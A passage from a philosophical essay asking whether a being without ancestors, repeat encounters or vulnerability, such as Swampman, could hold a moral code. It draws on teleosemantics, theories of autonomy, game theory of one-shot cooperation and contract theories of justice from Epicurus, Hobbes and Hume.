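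Ruth Millikan's objection to Swampman concerns his lack of an evolutionary past, not just of a childhood. She and Papineau defend teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a mental state represents by what selection favoured it for doing. For example, when a frog's eye sends its brain a certain signal, the frog's tongue shoots out to the left. Selection favoured this system because it caught insects, which it can do only when there is an insect on the left. According to the theory, the signal therefore represents that there is an insect on the left. If the signal is set off by a pellet that a boy has flicked past the frog, it is false, because the tongue then fails to do what selection favoured it for.

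No part of Swampman has a function of this kind. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, remarks that if his brain makes good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Since nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, she concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think at all. If she is right, he has no moral code, because he has no standards he could misapply or fall short of.

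The most troubling objection to this came from Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student in London, who asked Papineau whether it would be all right to eat Swampman. Papineau recounts the exchange in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. He first thought of answering that Swampman might be conscious even without beliefs, but Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing is clearly wrong when the victim makes plans and forms relationships, and a creature without beliefs can do neither. Papineau agreed that killing a swamp person for meat would be wrong.

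Papineau's solution was to separate what beliefs do for us from the states that do it. In the actual world, those states have a history of selection, much as the liquid that quenches thirst and fills rivers is H2O. But a traveller dying of thirst on another planet would drink a different liquid that did the same things. Papineau argued that our moral concern is likewise with what beliefs do, and Swampman has states that do it. This rescues the theory but makes it less relevant here. If Swampman's states can do enough of what beliefs do to make it wrong to eat him, they may also do enough for him to hold himself to a rule.

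Papineau has since taken a harder line, writing that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". He points out that representational systems have evolved separately in many animals but share many features, such as the ability to recognise the same object from different angles and to learn from results. He argues that these features occur together because of similar selection pressures, and draws a comparison with swallows, bats and dragonflies, which selection has separately equipped to catch insects in flight. He concludes that a history of such selection is what makes something a representation.

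Peter Schulte objects that a history cannot explain how a brain works now, since Swampman's brain works equally well without one. Papineau replies that the history explains why the features go together across species, not how they arise in each animal. This may be a good way to classify animals, but it would exclude a bat made by lightning from the insect-catchers even though the bat caught and killed moths as they do. Swampman's states might likewise not count as beliefs and still stop him from lying.

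Papineau also accepts that his theory depends on Swampman being imaginary. If the world contained many swamp people, science would not have found that all believers have a history of selection. Because the theory generalises from the believers we know, all of whom evolved, it can't prove that an unevolved being could never think. But Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that teleosemanticists cannot dismiss the Swampman objection as fiction, because the same objection can be made using real organisms.

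Besides, selection may not require generations. Papineau allows that learning may select among connections within a single brain, arguably giving them functions too. If so, Swampman could acquire real thoughts by trial and error. Millikan would not accept this, because she holds that learning fixes what our thoughts are about only with the help of an evolutionary past.

### Goodness and life forms

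Another reason to doubt that Swampman can be moral comes from Philippa Foot's account of what makes a person good. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she drew on Michael Thompson's work on how we describe living things. Oaks need deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it. Foot thought that we evaluate people in a similar way. Human beings can't live well unless they can rely on one another's promises, so a person who breaks promises lightly is defective as a human being.

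Swampman may not be a human being. Millikan points out that biologists define a species by descent, so an animal that resembled a dog but was not born of dogs would not be a dog. She infers that Swampman is neither tall nor short, strong nor weak, because these words compare an individual with its biological group. By the same reasoning, he would be neither a good man nor a bad one. Thompson thought that even eating and breathing depend on the form of life something belongs to, which makes it doubtful that Swampman is alive.

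But Foot's standards do not come from evolution. She distinguished an adaptation, which concerns the history of a species, from a function, which concerns the part a feature plays in the lives of the species' present members. Suppose lightning made a whole village of swamp people, who farmed, raised children and relied on one another's word. They would seem to have a way of life, and a villager who cheated the others would fall short by its standards.

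A solitary Swampman is a harder case, because there are no others of his kind whose general way of life could be a standard for judging him. This affects whether we can call him good or bad, but not whether he has a code. Similarly, a botanist who finds a single specimen of an unknown plant can count its leaves even if she can't tell whether it is healthy.

### Would the code be its own?

Even if Swampman can think, it seems strange to praise him for his honesty, since he did nothing to become honest. In a similar case from Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work, and her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean has scientists secretly rewire Beth until her values match Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous, meaning she governs herself by her own values, and that Beth to a significant extent is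 not. Since the two now have the same psychology, he attributes the difference to their histories. Harry Frankfurt disagreed. He held that what we are matters more than how we came to be that way, because none of us controls what forms us.

Mele mainly requires that certain things did not happen in an agent's past. The scientists bypassed Beth's ability to reconsider her own values. An adult who came into existence in an instant, with values already in place, would have had no earlier values for anyone to override. Mele can therefore allow that an agent like Swampman is responsible from the start.

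John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that responsible people act from a process that responds to reasons, and that they have made this process their own. People make it their own by coming to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. They must also base this view of themselves on evidence, which children usually get from how adults react to them. Swampman would have the right view of himself immediately, but his memories of praise and blame would be false. He could gather real evidence within days, even from people he met only once. Their account therefore rules out his being responsible as soon as he appears, but it does not require an evolutionary past.

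Mele also imagined an agent designed in advance. Diana, who knows all the facts and laws of a deterministic universe, assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular action thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and acts after careful reflection. Fischer thinks Ernie is responsible, because his ways of reasoning are his own and nobody overrode his values. Mele adds that anyone who thinks responsibility is possible in a deterministic universe should see no important difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's.

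In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) holds that a system has free will if we cannot adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent that has goals, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. He thinks moral responsibility also requires moral cognition. He does not require the system to have any particular history.

None of these disputes settles whether an agent has a code. After the operation, Beth believes in hard work, whether or not she deserves credit for it. If she didn't, the operation would have failed. History may affect whether we should praise or blame someone for living by a code, but that doesn't show that a person with the wrong history has no code.

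### Gudmunsen's case for evolving moral agents

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that design usually prevents an agent from being moral. He holds that a moral agent must have something like beliefs and goals, respond to moral reasons about as widely and precisely as an ordinary adult, and be generally responsible for its actions, which requires autonomy. He does not require consciousness, because people recognise moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious.

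A machine could meet some of these requirements by applying a database of human moral decisions to new cases. Gudmunsen thinks it would respond to moral reasons but always defer to us. His more general worry is about an action's causal source, by which he means the factor that most strongly and reliably influences whether the action happens. When you travel home, the source is normally your decision, but if a kidnapper would have taken you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper. Gudmunsen proposes that nobody acts autonomously when the causal source of the action is something another agent did. Designers are usually the causal source of what their creations do, but parents are not the source of what their child does, because deciding to have a child does little to settle how the child will act.

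He therefore suggests letting artificial organisms evolve, so that natural forces shape them more than their designers do. They would need to develop impulses to help others, then social skills like those of chimpanzees, and finally moral concepts. He expects the concepts to be the hardest step, and admits that a designer who supplied them in some other way might undermine the organisms' autonomy.

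This argument does not show that a moral agent must have evolved. Gudmunsen's condition rules out only other agents as sources. In a variation on Beth's story, an electrical field rewires her by accident, and he accepts that she is still autonomous. By the same reasoning, Swampman, who was created by lightning, would be autonomous too. Gudmunsen also accepts that a random process could in principle produce an autonomous agent, though he doubts it would produce a coherent one. He presents evolution as a pathway to moral agency and says he is not trying to identify necessary conditions.

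An evolutionary past would not guarantee autonomy either. Gudmunsen regards dogs as a borderline case of design, because people bred them selectively over many generations. If he is right, a dog could have millions of years of ancestors and still lack the autonomy that Swampman has.

The condition is also questionable. If scientists rewire one Beth and an electrical field changes another in exactly the same way, it is hard to see why only the second should be responsible for what she does next. Gudmunsen replies that people born in Nazi Germany by bad luck are still responsible for what they do, whereas we would excuse them if somebody had arranged their circumstances to produce those actions. But perhaps we would excuse them because we could blame somebody else, not because they were any less autonomous.

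Learning might also weaken a designer's control. Davenport argues that a robot's makers are responsible for its hardware and its learning program, but not for rules it picks up from chance encounters. Gudmunsen thinks designers are still the main source of what all present learning machines do. Their disagreement depends on how far experience can move a being away from what its makers intended, and a being without ancestors might change a great deal.

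## Does cooperation require meeting the same partner again?

A being without ancestors could still learn from the people it deals with. But because it never deals with anyone twice, it would never learn what most people learn early, that favours tend to be returned. Biologists and economists have long treated repeated dealings as a main reason why unrelated individuals cooperate. If nothing else could lead them to cooperate, and if Curry is right that morality exists for the sake of cooperation, the being would have little use for a moral code. Game theory offers a way to check whether something else could, because it gives exact conditions under which helping benefits the helper. Suppose for now that the being wants some things that other agents can give it.

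### A gift worth three times its cost

Two travellers pass each other in a desert. One has spare bread and the other has spare water. Each must decide whether to leave some for the other, without knowing what the other will do. A traveller who gives loses 1 (c = 1), and the one who receives gains 3 (b = 3). This is the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes the repeated version as the most basic model of reciprocity. The table shows the first traveller's payoff.

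| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| She gives | 2 | −1 |
| She keeps | 3 | 0 |

If the other traveller gives, she gets 3 by keeping and only 2 by giving. If he keeps, she gets 0 by keeping and loses 1 by giving. Keeping is better by 1 whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So if both reason this way, they each get 0, although they could have had 2 each by giving. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, and they call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting".

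Now suppose the travellers cross the desert regularly, and after every meeting they have a chance w of meeting again. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that selection could then favour returning help. In 1981 Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton worked out when this holds, using a strategy called tit-for-tat, which gives at the first meeting and then copies the other's last move. Two travellers who play tit-for-tat each gain 2 at every meeting. They meet 1/(1 − w) times on average, so each expects a total of 2/(1 − w). A traveller who always keeps gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player at the first meeting and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat therefore does better when 2/(1 − w) is more than 3, that is, when w is more than one third. If the chance of meeting again is one in two, tit-for-tat gains 4 and always keeping gains 3. If it is one in five, tit-for-tat gains only 2.5, so always keeping does better.

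For other costs and benefits, the same steps show that a population of reciprocators can resist a defector when w > c/b. This condition doesn't explain how reciprocity gets started, since a lone tit-for-tat player among people who never give loses 1 to each new partner and gets nothing back. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies submitted by other researchers (*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*), but many of the strategies it met there were also willing to cooperate.

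For our being, w is zero, so no gift is valuable enough to meet the condition. Reputation can take the place of a second meeting when other people see or hear about how someone behaved, but our being has no reputation to gain or lose, so cooperation would need some other basis.

### Relatives and people of the same type

Kinship is one possible basis for cooperation. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. With our numbers, r must be more than one third, so selection favours helping full siblings (one half) but not half-siblings (one quarter). The siblings don't have to meet again, because the benefit to the gene is the same if the sister takes the bread and never returns.

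Relatedness isn't always enough for helping to evolve, though. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) explain in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that relatives who live near one another often also compete. If a woman helps her sister to raise another child, that child may take the place of a nephew or a cousin. When competition is exactly as local as help, the two effects cancel out and helping does not evolve, however large the benefit.

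The being has no relatives, but family matters in Hamilton's rule only because it directs help towards other helpers, and other things can do that too. Suppose that receiving help adds 3 and giving it subtracts 1, and that helpers meet other helpers half of the time, while everyone else meets a helper one time in ten. A helper then averages 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 per meeting, and a non-helper averages 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Helpers do better because the difference between the two chances, 0.4, is more than one third. Biologists and economists call this difference assortment.

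The economists Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked what preferences selection would produce under assortment if people could not see what their partners wanted. They allowed for almost any preferences, and a particular mixture of selfishness and morality came out of the mathematics. An agent with this mixture, whom they call homo moralis, values an action x, when her partner does y, at

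(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is her payoff from doing x when the partner does y, and π(x, x) is what she would get if the partner also did x. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. She is purely selfish when κ is 0, and when it is 1 she does only what would be best for her if everybody did the same, a rule that Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative.

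In the donation game, giving lowers the first payoff by 1, whatever the partner does. It raises the second by 2, because homo moralis gets 2 if both give and 0 if both keep. She therefore gives when 2κ is more than 1 − κ, which means κ is more than one third. In general κ must exceed c/b, the same threshold that w had to exceed. But if her κ is high enough, she gives even to someone she knows will keep, so she isn't reciprocating.

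Alger and Weibull proved that selection favours a degree of morality, κ, equal to the degree of assortment. If partners meet completely at random, assortment is zero and selection favours purely selfish agents. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) infers that people would behave less morally in markets than in business partnerships if markets bring people together more randomly. A being that meets thousands of strangers once each resembles the market case. If it descended from a line of such beings, the theorem would predict that it was selfish.

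But this being didn't descend from anything, and the theorem addresses a version of the origin question, namely which preferences would spread through a population over many generations. A single being could still have a κ of one half because somebody made it that way, or by accident, as Swampman did. It would give bread to every stranger it passed. It would do less well than a selfish being in the same desert, but since it has no descendants to compete for, this need not change what it does.

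### Being visibly trustworthy

Alger and Weibull's result that selection favours selfishness assumes that people cannot see one another's preferences. They note that when people can see them, selection usually favours preferences other than pure selfishness, even if partners meet at random. The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), arguing that emotions such as guilt and anger commit us to acting against our interests, and that we benefit because others can tell we have these emotions.

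Suppose the travellers choose in turn. She decides whether to leave bread, and then he decides whether to leave water. If he cares only about himself, he will take the bread and keep the water. She expects this, so she leaves nothing, and both get 0. But suppose she can see that he would be miserable if he took the bread and gave nothing in return. Then she leaves the bread, he leaves the water, and both get 2. Leaving the water lowers his payoff by 1, but he gained 3 from the bread, which she left only because she could see he would reciprocate. She needn't be certain that he will. If she thinks the chance is q, her expected payoff from giving is 3q − 1, so she should give when q is more than one third.

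Akdeniz and van Veelen think commitment explains human behaviour better than theories built on the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Relatedness within groups of human foragers is similar to that in groups of chimpanzees or gorillas, and our dealings are no more repeated, so neither kinship nor repetition explains why we cooperate so much more. They suggest the difference lies in the games we play, in which people plan ahead and work together in stages, giving the person who moves last a chance to cheat. Commitment would also explain why people care so much about sincerity and about whether somebody *would* have done the same for them. A being that never met anyone twice could also care whether others would have done the same for it.

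The obvious problem is that people could fake the signs. A man who looked as though he would reciprocate, but wouldn't, would get 3 while the honest man got 2, so selection would favour fakes until people stopped trusting the signs. Akdeniz and van Veelen set this aside and look at how people behave. In experiments, many people return money that a stranger has entrusted to them, and many reject an insultingly small share of a sum even though rejecting it leaves them with nothing. This is good evidence that people are disposed to act in these ways, but it doesn't explain how strangers recognise those dispositions in each other.

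A commitment can also be too generous. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which people act through AI agents. Some of the people are selfish. Others would gladly cooperate if they expected the same in return, but they can't recognise one another. Anyone may choose an agent that can only cooperate, and the other side can see this choice. At first this works, because the willing cooperators respond by cooperating. But selfish people see the choice too, and exploit it. In the model, people who do better become more common over time, so the willing cooperators dwindle until nobody wants the restricted agent. The result changes if people can also refuse to deal after seeing the other side's agent. In one stable outcome, everybody chooses the restricted agent and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't.

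### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In Frank's account the commitment came from natural selection, but the philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent could choose it. He compared two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers always do whatever will get them the most, given what they expect others to do. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate too, provided the arrangement is reasonably fair, even when they could get more by cheating. With everybody else they behave like straightforward maximisers.

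If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would get 2 whenever they met one another, and straightforward maximisers would always get 0. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose that half the travellers are constrained. Two constrained travellers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise both keep. A straightforward traveller passes for a constrained one 20 per cent of the time. A constrained traveller then averages a gain of 1.6 when she meets her own kind and a loss of 0.2 when she meets the other kind, or a gain of 0.7 per meeting overall. A straightforward traveller averages 0.6 from constrained travellers and nothing from his own kind, or 0.3 overall.

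With these payoffs, if half the population is constrained, constrained people do better than cheats as long as they recognise one another more than twice as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, they must recognise one another more than six times as often as cheats fool them. A rational being might therefore choose constraint in one place but not in another, depending on whom it was likely to meet there.

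The main objection to Gauthier is that once the bread is in the traveller's bag and the other traveller is over the horizon, she has no apparent reason to leave the water. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit disagreed. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. The example seems decisive against Gauthier's general principle, but it is less clear whether it damages his conclusion. If the being can bind itself, it will leave the water, and the dispute is about whether to call this rational.

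### Programs that can read each other

Peter Danielson extended Gauthier's idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992) by writing the players as short computer programs that could inspect one another. He therefore had to specify exactly how a conditional cooperator decides. If two programs each give only when the other will, each needs the other's decision before it can make its own, and they could loop forever.

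Danielson also argued that Gauthier's constrained maximisers are more generous than they need to be, because they cooperate with players who would have cooperated anyway. His own favourite player, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if doing so is both necessary and sufficient to make the other player cooperate. Like a constrained maximiser, it gets 2 when it meets its own kind, but it gets 3 from a player who cooperates with everyone. Danielson still considered it a moral agent of a sort, because it doesn't cheat other reciprocal cooperators even when it could.

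The simplest way out of the circle is a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and otherwise keeps. Two copies get 2 each, and neither owner could gain by submitting a different program, since it would get at most 0 against this one. As Ao and Wu recount, Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other can sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The size of b doesn't matter as long as it is more than c. But matching is a very fragile basis for trust, because a single extra space in the other program would prevent cooperation.

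Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues found a more flexible method in 2014. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will give to it, and gives if it finds one. Two such programs give to each other, even if they are written quite differently. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs give". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and give, so it would be true. By the theorem, it is therefore provable, and both programs give. The researchers also designed a more prudent version, which keeps when it meets a program that gives to everybody, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

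These programs can cooperate without having a past or meeting again, but each must be able to read the other. A being with a readable design could cooperate this way with others like it. This would not work for an opaque being, or for a readable one among people who had no way to check what it was.

### Choosing for two

A reasoner might expect her partner to think as she does, even without inspecting the partner. In the early 1980s Douglas Hofstadter proposed that two perfectly rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision. Then either both give or both keep, and since both do better if both give, they should give. He called this "superrationality".

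The argument also works, within limits, when the other traveller's choice only sometimes matches hers. Let p be the chance that it does. If she gives, she expects 3p − 1. If she keeps, she gets 3 only when he fails to match her, so she expects 3(1 − p). Giving is better when p is more than two thirds. This condition is equivalent to the one-third threshold above, because two people tossing coins would match half of the time by luck, and only the excess over one half is informative. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) describes homo moralis's κ as the probability assigned to others acting like oneself. Suppose there is a one-third chance that he copies her, and that otherwise he tosses a coin. Their choices then match one third of the time because he copied and another third by luck, which makes two thirds.

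Many philosophers reject the argument because her giving does not cause him to give. Whatever he does, she would be better off by 1 if she kept. On their view, the correlation between the two choices makes her giving evidence that he will give, but does not give her a reason to do it. Defenders reply that people who reason this way predictably get 0 from one another, while people who reject this reasoning get 2. Decision theorists have debated this for decades. The defenders' position is most convincing when the two players are copies of one program, since it is hard to see how one copy could give while the other kept.

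Hofstadter asked twenty of his friends to play a single round against all the others at once. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid each player $3 and mutual defection paid each $1. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector won $43 and each cooperator $15, though everyone would have won $57 if all had cooperated. The friends were quite similar in education and interests, but they still didn't all make the same choice. The being in our question has even less in common with the strangers it meets, and two thirds may be a lot to expect.

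### Why do people help strangers they won't see again?

People often give to someone they will never meet again, even though keeping is the better choice in a one-time donation game. They tip waiters in cities they will never revisit, and in experiments many share money with anonymous strangers. Some evolutionary theorists think this doesn't show that cooperation can do without second meetings, because our minds are prepared for second meetings even when there won't be one.

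*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that nobody can be sure an encounter is the last. The study simulated populations of 500 agents for 10,000 generations. Agents met in pairs, and some pairs played a single round while others played many. Each agent saw only an unreliable clue about which kind of pair it was in. It used the clue and the known frequency of each kind to work out which was more likely, then either defected throughout or played tit-for-tat. Agents started with a near-zero chance of cooperating when they believed an encounter was one-shot, and this chance could evolve.

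In one set of runs, cooperating gave the partner three times what the cooperator gave up, half the encounters were one-shot, and agents who believed an encounter was one-shot were wrong 16 per cent of the time. The agents evolved to cooperate in 96 per cent of the encounters they believed were one-shot when repeated encounters averaged ten rounds, and in 87 per cent when they averaged five. When that belief was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, the agents still cooperated in 47 per cent of the encounters they believed were one-shot if repeated encounters averaged ten rounds.

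The payoffs in the donation game explain why. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, ten rounds of cooperation are worth 20 and defecting is worth 3, so an agent that mistakes a partner for a stranger loses 17. An agent that mistakes a stranger for a partner loses 1. If there is a 16 per cent chance that an apparent stranger is really a partner, defecting loses an average of 2.7 and saves an average of 0.8. Delton and colleagues also ran simulations in which the agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they required could evolve. These agents became very reluctant to conclude that an encounter was one-shot, so they cooperated in about 60 per cent of the encounters that really were.

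Akdeniz and van Veelen object that an agent can easily avoid both mistakes by defecting in the first round and starting to cooperate if the partner turns up again. Delton's agents could not do this, because an agent that began by defecting had to keep defecting. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that people in experiments are rather good at telling games with a high chance of repetition from games with a low one. These are serious objections to the theory as a complete account of human generosity. But the point that one mistake is worse than the other still holds wherever a bad first impression is hard to undo.

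Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that repetition may not explain cooperation even between people who keep meeting. In their models, one player sends any part of an endowment to another, who receives double the amount and can send something back, which also doubles. Because players can send a little or a lot, they can reciprocate in many ways. Some always return slightly more than they received, and some slightly less. Others return more than they received when it was little, but less when it was a lot. Earlier models had generally left out this last pattern, which Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity.

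The simulations covered populations of 40 groups with 24 members each, under 936 combinations of conditions, with 50 runs of each combination. When the models excluded ambiguous reciprocity, repeated interaction supported cooperation under a wide range of conditions. When they allowed it, cooperation often appeared but never lasted. Generous players drifted until ambiguous players could invade, and players who always returned less than they received then replaced the ambiguous ones. Increasing the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Competition between groups, in which groups with more resources tend to replace others, also failed to support cooperation on its own unless several conditions coincided. But repeated interaction and group competition together often produced high levels of cooperation within groups, far above the sum of what each achieved separately.

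The combined model predicts that people will be generous and return more than they receive within their group, but give little at first and return less outside it. Efferson and colleagues tested this with the Ngenika and Perepka, two horticultural groups who lived about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea and had no memory of fighting each other. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for a casual labourer, and knew only which group the other player came from. The first player sent between nothing and all five. The second player stated what she would send back for each possible transfer before learning the actual amount. The experimenter doubled whatever either player sent, and each pair played once.

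As predicted, first players sent more to members of their own group, and second players returned more than they received within the group and less outside it. Only the combined model reliably predicted this pattern, so the results are some evidence for that model. But the experiment can't show whether people inherited this disposition or learned it as children, when they found out whom their neighbours trusted. The models also pair people at random within groups, so they don't test Baumard's theory, in which people choose their partners.

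The human evidence gives some reason to doubt that our being would be generous. Delton's agents are generous because some of their ancestors' encounters were repeated, and Efferson's because their ancestors also belonged to competing groups. A being that knew it would never meet anyone twice couldn't mistake a repeated encounter for a single one, so it wouldn't need generosity as insurance against that error. But these theories explain how people came to be generous to strangers, and they don't imply that generosity requires a second meeting. The players in Papua New Guinea gave something to people they would probably never identify.

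People also don't seem to reach this generosity mainly by reasoning. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* reports an experiment in which more altruistic people cooperated more in their first one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while people with greater reasoning ability cooperated less. Perhaps the better reasoners saw that they would earn more by not cooperating and reasoned no further. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* notes that people may also cooperate in such games by applying a principle like the Golden Rule, which would take some thought but no calculation of advantage.

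### What each route requires

The table compares the routes, using a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 throughout. The last column is about the usual explanation of how agents come to cooperate by each route.

| Route | When giving pays or is favoured | Needs a second meeting? | Needs a history of selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | chance of another meeting above 1/3 | yes | no, if the agents can reason ahead |
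| Kinship | relatedness above 1/3 | no | yes |
| Assortment (homo moralis) | weight on "what if we both did this?" above 1/3 | no | yes, to explain the weight |
| Commitment through emotions | partner at least 1/3 sure of a return | no | yes, to explain the emotions |
| Constrained maximisation | recognition more than twice as frequent as deception, in an even mix | no | no |
| Programs that read each other | any benefit greater than the cost | no | no |
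| Mirrored choice | chance of matching above 2/3 | no | no |

Only direct reciprocity needs a second meeting. The last three routes also don't need ancestors, because they rely on transparency or similar reasoning. They would suit a being that had just appeared, if it met others who were readable or who thought as it did. But where such others are rare, as in a desert where only one traveller in ten is constrained, the being might have nobody to cooperate with. A designer could also give a being guilt or a high κ directly, so a "yes" in the last column describes only how these traits normally arise.

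Transparency and selection can also work together. Alger and Lehmann's *Evolution of Semi-Kantian Preferences in Two-Player Assortative Interactions* finds that one type able to resist invasion by others is purely Kantian towards its own type and applies a different standard to everyone else. Selection can therefore produce something close to what Gauthier thought rational agents would choose.

### A moral code, or only a good strategy?

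Suppose the being leaves water for a stranger, takes the bread and walks on. We can't tell from this whether it has a moral code. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) makes a similar point about evolution, which can lead agents to behave as the Golden Rule would require even if they don't consciously follow any such rule.

Gauthier thought that constrained maximisation was morality, or at least its rational core. He had a point, because a constrained maximiser passes up gains that she could safely take. When she already has the bread, she still leaves the water, even though nobody will come back to check, whereas the farmer left boundary stones alone only for fear of a beating.

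However, she adopted the disposition because it benefited her. If she learned that nobody would be able to read her from now on, and that a pill could change her disposition, she would take the pill if the disposition was only a strategy, since it would gain her nothing once it was invisible. If she refused because she thought it wrong to take a stranger's bread for nothing, she would be holding herself to a standard, whatever her original reasons for adopting the disposition. The origin question and the possession question can therefore have different answers within a single life. Frank's theory almost requires this, because a man who felt guilt only when it benefited him would not be committed to anything. Khan's *A commitment account of norm externalisation* traces part of our sense that right and wrong lie outside us to early forms of commitment in shared work such as hunting and foraging.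 If Khan is right, our ancestors also moved from useful commitments to moral ones, though they had companions.

The content of these strategies is another reason for doubt. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would take bread from a traveller who gives to everybody and leave her nothing in return, because it could get the bread without giving anything. Most people would call that taking advantage of her kindness. Foot's test would also count against it, since the player's only reason is its own gain. Commitment doesn't reliably lead to kindness either. In a game where one player proposes how to divide four euros and the other can only accept or reject, a responder who is visibly committed to rejecting anything less than three can get three. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that commitment can favour vengefulness, and even behaviour that leaves everybody worse off.

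Homo moralis comes closer to having a code. She asks what would happen if others did as she does, and she doesn't give less to a stranger who can't be trusted. But she universalises her own payoff. She also stops giving when the cost is too high. With a κ of one half, she gives when the cost is 1 but not when it rises to 2, since c/b is then two thirds. This need not disqualify her, because most decent people would give a stranger bread but not a kidney.

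A being that never meets anyone twice could still keep its agreements with strangers, and could do so because it thought it should. The strategic routes best explain fair exchange between parties who each have something to offer, but they give Gauthier's traveller no reason to leave water for someone who has no bread to offer in return.

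## What happens to justice if nobody can harm the being?

Strangers have a reason to treat a traveller decently if she can hurt them, even if she has no bread to trade. An invulnerable stranger lacks this reason. Since ancient Greece, some philosophers have argued that justice exists only among those who can hurt or help one another. If they are right, a being we could neither hurt nor help could never treat us unjustly, whatever it took from us. These arguments concern justice, meaning rules about violence, property, promises and fair shares. They leave open whether the being could be kind.

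### A pact not to harm

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon reports a popular view that people agree to be just because they lose more by suffering injustice than they gain by committing it. He adds that anyone who could commit it without suffering it would be mad to agree. Epicurus's *Principal Doctrines* defines natural justice as a covenant "to not harm one another or be harmed". Epicurus thought there was no justice or injustice towards animals that cannot make such a covenant, or towards peoples who cannot or will not make one. He also held that laws stop being just when they stop benefiting the people who live under them. So if a spell protected everyone in a village from injury, the village's law against wounding would stop being just once the spell took effect.

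The being could offer its half of the covenant by promising not to harm the villagers, but it would have no use for the same promise from them. It also lacks Epicurus's reason for keeping a covenant when nobody is watching. He thought injustice was bad only because wrongdoers fear punishment, and that even someone who has escaped detection countless times cannot be sure of escaping until he dies. A being that nobody can harm has no punishment to fear, so it would not need to hide what it did.

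Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are so nearly equal in body and mind that nobody can claim a benefit that others may not claim as well. He thought everyone naturally has a right to everything, including a right to rule everybody else, but nobody is strong enough to enforce it, so people give it up and appoint a sovereign to keep them safe. In the book's second part, *Of Common-Wealth*, he wrote that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason to do this, because he could have ruled and defended everybody as he saw fit. Hobbes concluded that God's right to rule us comes from power, not from having created us. Elsewhere he wrote that irresistible power justifies every action of whoever has it.

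Irresistible power requires more than invulnerability, since a ghost that nobody can injure but that cannot move anything could not rule anyone. Hobbes's conclusion also depends on his assumption that everyone starts with a right to everything. Someone who thinks a farmer starts with a right not to be robbed can agree that nobody could stop the being from robbing him and still think the robbery would wrong him.

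### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, part of a 1751 book, David Hume argued that justice exists only because it is useful. He supported this by imagining situations in which it would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would invent property, since taking things could injure no one. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need to bind others with promises. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owned it.

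Hume imagined creatures living among us who were rational, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us at all. They could own nothing, and would keep what they had only as long as we allowed it. He thought we and they would not even form a society, because a society requires some degree of equality.

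We would be the weak creatures in our dealings with an invulnerable and powerful being. Taking a farmer's whole harvest would be cruel of it but, on Hume's account, not unjust. The farmer could claim the grain as his own against his neighbours, but he could only appeal to the being for mercy.

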